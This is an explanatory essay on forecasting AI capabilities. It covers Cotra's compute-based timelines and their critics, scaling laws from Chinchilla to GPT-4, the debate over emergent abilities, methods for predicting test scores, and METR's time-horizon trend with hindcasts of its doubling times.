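Cotra had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input and said so in the report. The estimate relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. They stopped training each one when it matched AlexNet, the classifier from 2012, and recorded the compute used. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months.

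Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could tune their methods directly to the image test but not to a model that did not exist yet. Without this adjustment, the wait would have been about 24 years instead of 30. The rest of the error came from measuring progress on an easy task, matching AlexNet. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

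Epoch AI describes the usual way to define effective compute, which is to plot a model's abilities against its training compute before and after an innovation. If the improved method reaches the same ability with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3, and effective compute is 3 times the physical compute. This gives a single number only if the gain is the same at every level of ability. If an innovation helps large models more than small ones, the gain depends on the level at which researchers measure it.

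Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. In late 2022 Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved every nine months, an improvement of 2.5 times a year. In 2025 MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which describes the standard later estimate, by Ho and colleagues (2024), as about 3 times a year. That estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and only the main stage of training, before developers refine a model for particular uses. For models from 2023 to 2025, with that refinement included, MIRI found a rate of 16 to 60 times a year.

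Replacing the threefold gain in Cotra's equation with MIRI's figures would shorten the wait from 12 years to between 5 and 7. However, MIRI measured how quickly the computing power needed to reach an existing level of ability falls, while the equation requires the rate for new levels, which is harder to observe. That rate may be slower, because developers who are catching up can copy methods that others have already tested.

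The equation also treats algorithmic progress as independent of compute, but researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) represents this with a standard economic model:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the gain from better algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, while β sets how much harder new improvements become to find. If A and E grow at steady rates, A grows λ/β times as fast as E, so slower growth in experimental compute eventually slows algorithmic progress in proportion.

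Physical compute now grows by 0.56 orders of magnitude a year. If that rate halved while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the wait for a gain of twelve orders of magnitude in effective compute would lengthen from 12 to 16 years. If algorithmic progress also halved on a logarithmic scale, the wait would be 23 years. A forecaster who varies one input at a time will therefore underestimate how far the date could move.

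*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra used a wide distribution for the computing power needed for transformative AI but a single value for each growth rate. As a result, the model put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at only about 8%. AI chips have so far improved faster than Cotra assumed, although the same critique called the hardware forecast too optimistic.

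### Yudkowsky and nostalgebraist

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the AI discussion site LessWrong, rejected the whole method. He doubted that the amount of computation in the brain could be used to estimate how much a very different machine would need. He also expected new ideas to change AI too much for a steady rate of algorithmic progress to represent. Alexander compares such a change to the invention of aircraft, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

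Yudkowsky made the argument in a dialogue that Alexander's 2022 post quotes. A defender of the model says that the same method would also have given a date around 2050 if someone had used it in earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that such forecasts have never worked, and that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another forecast that puts AI 30 years away.

Cotra's forecast began with a wait of 30 years, but the 2022 revision cut it to 18. Alexander also finds that no new approach had replaced deep learning by early 2026. The closest candidate was reasoning models, and the length of tasks AI could complete grew faster after they arrived in 2024. But this finding is a weak test of Yudkowsky's claim, because researchers count almost anything that reduces the compute needed as algorithmic progress. A major new idea could therefore appear in their data as an unusually good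 year.

Yudkowsky did better at predicting the direction of Cotra's error. He expected AI well before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would find something better. Cotra's and Crox's revisions both moved the date earlier, and progress so far has come through deep learning.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to repeat evolution. The objection is serious with Cotra's inputs, because the wait would rise from 30 years to 43 if price-performance stopped improving, and would grow longer once spending reached its limit.

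Cheaper chips matter much less with the later growth rates. Without them, the wait lengthens only from 12 years to 14, because spending and algorithms provide most of the growth. Spending cannot rise this fast indefinitely, so the objection would matter more again if the threshold turned out to be much higher. In a side remark that proved more important, nostalgebraist questioned the algorithmic forecast because it depended on one paper about image classifiers. That forecast became the largest error in the model.

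### The same equation for a hardware forecast

Moore's 1965 forecast has the same form as Cotra's, with ten doublings, at one a year, needed to reach 65,000 components. But Moore was predicting the number of components itself, and he took his growth rate from measurements.

Suppose Moore had instead forecast when a chip could do a particular job, and had guessed that the job needed 65,000 components. If that guess could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, the date could be wrong by ten years if the number of components doubled every year, or by 20 years at the two-year pace he adopted later, even though his extrapolation of the trend would be just as good.

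Not knowing how much computing power AI needs can therefore produce errors as large as many of those in the AI surveys, even if AI forecasters are no less skilled than hardware forecasters. It could even explain the error in Simon's chess forecast. He was off by thirty years, which corresponds to a factor of about 33,000 in computing power, far less than the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's anchors. But this does not show that Simon's mistake was to underestimate the computation that chess required.

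Cotra's forecast also shows that the threshold cannot explain the whole gap. With the threshold fixed, the two errors in growth rates account for all 18 years between 2050 and 2032. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that difference comes from algorithmic progress, which had no long and consistent record like the one for transistors. The price of compute did have such a record, but Cotra's first forecast of it for 2025 was still too low by a factor of about ten. At a doubling every 2.5 years, that is an error of about eight years in a forecast of hardware alone.

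Forecasters can reduce the problem by estimating a limit instead of a date. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends this use of Cotra's model. Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough. That anchor is 14 orders of magnitude above GPT-3, so the equation gives 2055 at Cotra's growth rate and 2034 at the later one. Forecasters do not have to choose the correct anchor to set a limit, but the limit still changes by 21 years depending on which growth rate they use.

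Even with a precise target, forecasters can't be sure when AI will reach it unless they know how much compute that will take. A score of 50% on the MATH benchmark is as definite a target as 65,000 components on a chip, but Steinhardt's forecasters in 2021 could not tell how much compute and algorithmic improvement it would require.

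## From training loss to particular abilities

Cotra had to guess how much compute a transformative model would need, because nobody had trained anything close to one. Developers of language models can work from measurements instead. They train a series of small models, record how performance changes with compute, and extend the trend to a model they have not built. This works well for training loss, a model's average error at predicting the next piece of text. But forecasting what the model will be able to do also requires predicting test scores from the loss and useful work from the test scores, and forecasts go wrong much more often at these later steps.

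### From compute to loss

A language model processes text as a series of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Training loss is the average over a very large number of tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this average to a model's size, data and compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with three terms:

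L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the predicted loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training run.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal model, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A ÷ N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B ÷ D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.

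Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from models they have already trained. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can use the formula to find the model size and amount of text that give the lowest loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The fitted law implied that a model a quarter of that size, trained on over four times as much text, would make better use of the same compute. To check this, the team trained such a model, Chinchilla, which beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU.

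Using an earlier scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They attribute the difference partly to Kaplan's training schedule, which was the same for every model and made short training runs look less effective than they could be. A scaling law therefore describes the results of one training method, and it can change when researchers find a better method.

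The published constants also contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 models from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, which distorted the constants and made them look far too certain. Confidence intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is:

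L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

For a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the corrected ones give 1.97. By the corrected formula, getting from 1.97 to 1.92 takes ten times as much compute, or almost two years of growth at the recent rate of 3.6 times a year. Loss changes slowly, so a small error in its level can mean a large error in time, as with the 1980 forecast of world population. The correction did not change the main advice, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed after varying the original analysis in several ways.

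Loss also gives little information about ability. By the corrected formula, a hundred times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.89, which would raise the typical probability given to the correct next token (the geometric mean) from 13.9% to 15.2%. Nobody could tell from these figures which examinations the larger model would pass.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known test of a scaling law on a commercial model comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula that depends only on compute, C:

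L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without any partial results, and measured the loss on its own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI describes the forecast as highly accurate. It gives no percentage error, but its chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted line.

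A factor of 10,000 is more than 13 doublings, compared with the ten in Moore's 1965 forecast. But OpenAI's task was easier in one respect, because it knew how much compute the run would use and applied the same training methods throughout, whereas Moore had to predict what a whole industry would achieve by a given year. More recent work has extrapolated scaling laws in public, though by a smaller factor. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* cites a 2026 article by Will Held and the Marin Community on scaling laws that extrapolate to 300 times the compute used to fit them.

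OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It then averaged the logarithm of the success rate in each group, which follows a smoother trend than the rate itself. The published forecast for one group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

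This forecast was registered before training ended, but the choice of problems made it easier. The method takes the logarithm of the success rate, which is undefined at zero, so it works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally. It therefore can't cover problems that only a much larger model can solve, which are the ones that would show a new ability.

Some trends also changed direction. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. GPT-4 also scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI reported no advance forecast of that change.

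### How steady progress can produce a jump

A score can rise suddenly even if the model improves steadily. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 100 steps | Chance of a correct answer |
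|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 20 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% |
| 95% | 5 | 60% |
| 99% | 1 | 90% |

Halving the errors from 40 to 20 per 100 steps adds about 10 points to the score. Halving them again adds 24 points, and a third halving adds 25. A forecaster who saw only the final scores would see almost no change, then a steep climb.

The early progress may not even show up in test scores. On a test of 100 such problems, a model with 60% accuracy per step has a better than even chance of solving none, so it would often score no better than a model with 30%. A small error in predicting accuracy per step also produces a larger error in the predicted score. Someone who predicts 95% when the true figure is 90% will predict a score of 60% instead of 35%.

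Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use the same reasoning to connect scores with loss. If an answer consists of a fixed number of tokens and every one must be right, then approximately:

accuracy = e^(−number of tokens × loss per token)

As loss falls smoothly, accuracy on long answers stays near zero and then climbs. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one mistake can cause others, and a model that writes out its work can sometimes correct a mistake. Even so, the formula reproduces the general shape of many published results.

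### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 many researchers thought such jumps were a basic property of large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ FLOP.

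LaMDA needed five times as much compute as GPT-3 for the same jump in performance, which makes it hard to assign each ability a fixed compute threshold. Wei and colleagues also warned that better training data could lower the threshold for any ability.

Experts could also misread a lack of progress. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, even when trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times as much compute.

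Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. They tested this in several ways:

- They gave GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and scored the same answers twice. The share of fully correct answers jumped, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly.
- They added more test problems and found that even the small models did better than chance. Earlier tests had been too short to detect it.
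- They examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for an answer that is nearly right.
- They produced similar jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it fell even while the scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues replied, in effect, that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. When they scored LaMDA's probabilities with the Brier score, its jumps on those tests disappeared.

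A jump in scores is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside a model, but sudden changes may still happen. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however researchers score it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which an all-or-nothing score cannot explain. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

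The two positions differ less in practice for forecasters than the dispute suggests. A user who needs the right sum gets little from an answer with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A smooth underlying trend helps only if forecasters can measure it in small models and use it to predict a large model's score. Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to predict when scores would start to rise. Several later studies tried to find a method that could predict this.

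### Predicting test scores from scale

The first attempts fitted S-shaped curves to the scores of existing models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) explain in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that Owen (2024) fitted such curves to released models from several developers, using compute as the measure of scale. But developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so two models trained with equal compute can have very different scores.

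Ruan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring ability directly. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and the main one alone explained nearly 80%. Within each family, the main factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. They could then predict a model's score on a new test from its factors instead of its compute.

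Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to 47 weaker models and predicting the scores of 30 stronger ones. Its predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute for four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. It also predicted GPT-4's scores on tests of acting as an agent, using data only from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, and they reported that the forecasts also held for models released between then and September, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

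These results are good, but most forecasters are trying to answer a harder question. The method predicts a model's score on a difficult test from its scores on simpler tests, so the model must already exist. To forecast a future model, one would first have to predict its factors, which again requires estimating how efficiently its developer will use compute.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step at which predictability disappears. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice tests and calculated, for each question, how closely a model's result followed its training compute. On a set of difficult science questions, they found the following:

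1. When they used the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions.
2. When they compared that probability with the probabilities of the other listed answers, only about 40% of the questions had so high a correlation.
3. When they recorded only whether the model chose the right answer, the share fell further.

Most of the loss in predictability came from the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and one wrong option 1%, and spreads the rest over words that are not options. A larger model gives the same two answers 4% and 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model now chooses the wrong option. A forecaster would need to predict both probabilities. The Brier score, a continuous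 measure that had removed the jumps in the 2023 study, was hardly more predictable than accuracy because it also depends on the probabilities of wrong answers.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study rose in a straight line with a suitable transformation of the loss. Scores did so on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated too much to fit or showed no trend.

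Small changes in the experiment could also change the trend. When two research groups tested models on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one found a clean trend and the other found that scores rose and fell. Measuring the loss on program code instead of web pages could reverse which training data seemed better. Unlike a transistor count, the relationship between loss and ability apparently depends on which laboratory measures it. Lourie and colleagues add that better techniques might fix this, as they did for training neural networks, which also used to be unreliable.

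The models in the 2024 studies are now far behind the best ones, and newer forecasting methods have replaced simple curves. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the histories of many open models to predict how scores tend to develop. It uses a model's scores so far and its loss on individual tokens, without assuming a particular curve. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. These averages do not show how well the method predicts a sudden rise on a task where every score so far has been near zero.

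van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, worked on that case. Their idea is to make a test easier by a controlled amount, so that even weak models get some answers right. They used three kinds of hint. They showed the model the first part of a worked solution, showed it a solution with some of the words hidden, or combined its next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model that had seen the solution. Scores rose smoothly as the hints became stronger, and a stronger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. They could therefore fit one formula to both:

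score = F(β₁ × scale + β₂ × hint + β₃)

F is an S-shaped curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling, and scale is the logarithm of compute or the number of parameters. Setting the hint to zero gives the forecast of a large model's score on the original test.

The main experiment used the Delphi models, which were all built the same way and trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. The largest solved 25.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted this score to within 3 percentage points using only models with at most a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest one's compute only reduced the error to 12 points.

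Hints reduced the median error in predicted scores from 21 points to 4.3 across Delphi and several families of finished models, on three mathematics and general knowledge tests. In the worst example, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted a score of almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. With hints, the prediction was off by 3 points.

The 21-point error for ordinary curves is much larger than the 3.56 in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, mainly because the tests were different. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out cases in which every model already scored above zero, since those are easier to predict. Average errors like these depend on how many difficult tasks the researchers include.

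Hinted forecasts also have limits. Two models trained in the same way can differ by chance, and when van Adrichem and colleagues used one model per budget instead of three, the average error for Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The largest Delphi model used only about a third as much compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, so its results do not show that the method works for today's largest models. The method also needs a correct solution to every problem as a source of hints, so nobody could have used it to predict when AI would solve the open problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

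### Training after the main run, longer reasoning and tools

All these formulas describe models trained by known methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which test scores followed simple trends as compute increased, when developers kept the conditions fixed. But AI companies keep changing the conditions, and some of the most important changes since 2023 don't appear in Hoffmann's formula.

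One is reinforcement learning after the main training run. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This can greatly improve a model's reasoning without changing N or D. Two models with the same size, training text and loss at the end of the main run can therefore end up with very different abilities.

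Forecasters could reasonably ignore this stage in 2023. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the additional training it used at the time, which relied on human feedback. The company concluded that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from the first stage. This result gave forecasters no reason to expect that a new kind of training would produce o3's jump on FrontierMath in late 2024.

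A model's score can also rise without any change in its training loss if it uses more computation to answer each question or has access to tools. Suppose a model gets 80% of steps right. If checking its work lets it correct half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 90%, and its score on ten-step problems rises from 11% to 35%. If instead five of the ten steps are calculations that a program can do perfectly, the score rises from 11% to 33%.

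Tests on small models may fail to show that a new method is worth using. Wei and colleagues list several techniques that helped only large models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers only if it had been trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Training models to follow written instructions made those at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and below perform worse but improved those at 10²³, although another group soon made the technique work in smaller models of a different design.

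Once a technique exists, its benefits can be fairly predictable. Ruan and colleagues used weak models to forecast how much stronger ones would gain on GSM8K from writing out their steps, and how much more they would gain from taking the most common of five answers. But nobody could have fitted a curve for reasoning models before the first one was trained. Chip forecasts also depended on future inventions, but the effects of those inventions showed up in a single measure, transistor count, which already had a long trend. New training methods affect some abilities much more than others, and a forecaster has to guess which ones.

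### From test scores to paid work

High test scores don't guarantee that a model can do a job. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, while a client's project may involve many files, unclear instructions and several pieces of work that must fit together. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. When the index was published in October 2025, evaluators judged the best agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects.

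Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting. In the company's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Astra could answer nearly all the research-level questions in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but it matched a professional on only about a fifth of freelance projects.

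The ten-step example suggests one reason why the scores were low and then rose rapidly. If a project had ten parts and the client would accept it only if all ten were good enough, a success rate of 2.5% for the project would correspond to 69% for each part, 21% to 86%, and 41.3% to 92%. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but a moderate improvement in reliability could account for most of the change.

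In log-odds, the best score on the index rose by 3.3 in 13 months, or about 0.25 a month. FrontierMath scores had risen at the same rate between November 2024 and the end of 2025. A forecaster who applied that rate to the index's starting score of 2.5% would have predicted 40% for November 2026, which was almost exactly right. But the slower FrontierMath rate, measured from o3's score of 24%, would have given only 6%, and in October 2025 there was no good reason to expect scores on freelance work to rise at either rate.

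Practical tests also give forecasters less data, because people have to judge the finished projects and long tasks are expensive to run. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a simulated network attack in a UK AI Security Institute test costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. Researchers can run a short mathematics test on dozens of small models to find a trend, but few could afford to do that with tasks like this, and most small models would probably score zero.

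Even the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure economic effects. A freelance project has a description, a deadline and a finished product, which probably makes it easier to hand to an AI agent than most salaried jobs. Companies must also decide to use the agent, check its work and accept responsibility for its mistakes. Scaling laws don't predict these decisions, so a forecast of AI's effect on employment could be wrong about them even if its predicted test scores were all correct.

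## What current forecasting methods can and cannot do

Forecasters of transistor counts had a constant unit, decades of data, a growth rate that changed slowly, and error ranges they could test with hindcasts. AI forecasters now use several methods that borrow from this approach, but each lacks at least two of these advantages.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most influential method comes from METR, the evaluation organization behind RE-Bench. It measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to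 another takes about an hour, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours.

To find these times, METR gave skilled people the tasks and timed them. It collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. In one group of 558 attempts, only 286 succeeded. The length of a task is the geometric mean of its successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR later had no usable timing for 29% of its tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

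Each model then attempts the tasks, usually several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task length)

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The log-odds are zero at that length, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

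The same curve gives the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that this length was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies that β is about 0.6 (1.39, the log-odds of 80%, divided by log₂ 5). If that still holds, a model with a horizon of 27 hours will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 95% of the time on tasks of just under an hour. The horizon is therefore much longer than the tasks someone could safely leave to the model unchecked.

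This calculation does not assume that horizons grow exponentially. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit does not use release dates, so the growth comes from the data.

But an hour of task length is a less consistent unit than a transistor. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Progress from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could also level off or rise sharply among tasks longer than those METR has tested. However, when Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, the chart looked almost identical to METR's. The trend seems to describe progress on these tasks well, even where the number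 of minutes is misleading.

### Successive doubling times

Kwa and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the best models' horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. They projected from this trend that horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

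Later estimates gave shorter doubling times. Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In January, METR (2026) released a revised set of 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

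| Published | Tasks | Period | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original | Since 2019 | 7 |
| August 2025 | Original | 2025 only | 4.4 |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2023 | 5.4 |
| January 2026 | Revised | Since 2023 | 4.3 |
| January 2026 | Original | Since 2024 | 3.6 |
| January 2026 | Revised | Since 2024 | 2.9 |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Current pace | 3.6 |

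Part of this change came from revising the set of tasks. Between the original and revised sets, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make growth look faster, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 5.4 months to 4.3. By contrast, the transistor count of a 1975 chip does not need to be revised when a new chip comes out.

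### A hindcast of the time horizon

A forecaster who started from a one-hour time horizon in March 2025 and assumed a doubling every seven months would have predicted about seven hours by November 2026, after 2.9 doublings in 20 months. Kinniment and colleagues report up to 27 hours for public models, which is 3.7 times as long, or 1.9 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the forecast would have been about seven months behind.

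The next table compares this with forecasts that start from later data. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimate for GPT-5 in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes. The January forecasts start from METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model. Positive errors again mean the forecast was too late.

| Data available in | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 | Signed error (months) |
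|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 7 months | 7 hours | +7 |
| August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 135 days | 24 hours | +1 |
| January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 196 days | 19 hours | +2 |
| January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 131 days | 37 hours | −2 |
| January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 89 days | About 90 hours | −6 |

The three January doubling times come from METR's own update and cover the periods since 2019, 2023 and 2024. A forecaster had no clear way to choose between them, and the choice changed a ten-month forecast by a factor of almost five. But because horizons grow so quickly, even the worst of these forecasts was off by only about seven months.

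The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks again before November. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the older tasks. Growth from 12 hours to 27 over the next nine and a half months would mean one doubling every eight months, less than half the pace METR measured with the new tasks. Either the February figure was too high or the new tasks give shorter horizons than the old ones would. In the second case, the March 2025 forecast was later than the table shows.

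The February figure could easily have been too high. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the set had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. Only 19 of the software tasks were longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its revised set that took eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the other 26.

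In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty about the time humans need for each task affects the results. Treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would cancel out in a hindcast because it affects all horizons equally. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and an error that affects only the new, longer tasks would not cancel out.

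Cotra's forecasts show how such noise can mislead. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. At the pace METR measured in November, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to about 35 by the end of December, still within the January range. Cotra had also doubted that METR could make tasks hard enough to measure the true figure, so the higher guess may still be right for the older kind of task.

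Longer tasks may make the measure more expensive and less meaningful. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Cotra argues that projects lasting months are mostly collections of shorter tasks that different people could do in parallel. If so, a model that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size, and a horizon of a year would mean little more than a horizon of two weeks. Cotra expects dividing up projects this way to work only partly, because dividing up a large project is a long task too.

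### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks on one scale, so that a trend can continue after any one benchmark is saturated. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it uses item-response theory, the statistical method that lets examiners compare students who took different tests. In its usual form:

log-odds of a correct answer = slope × (ability − difficulty)

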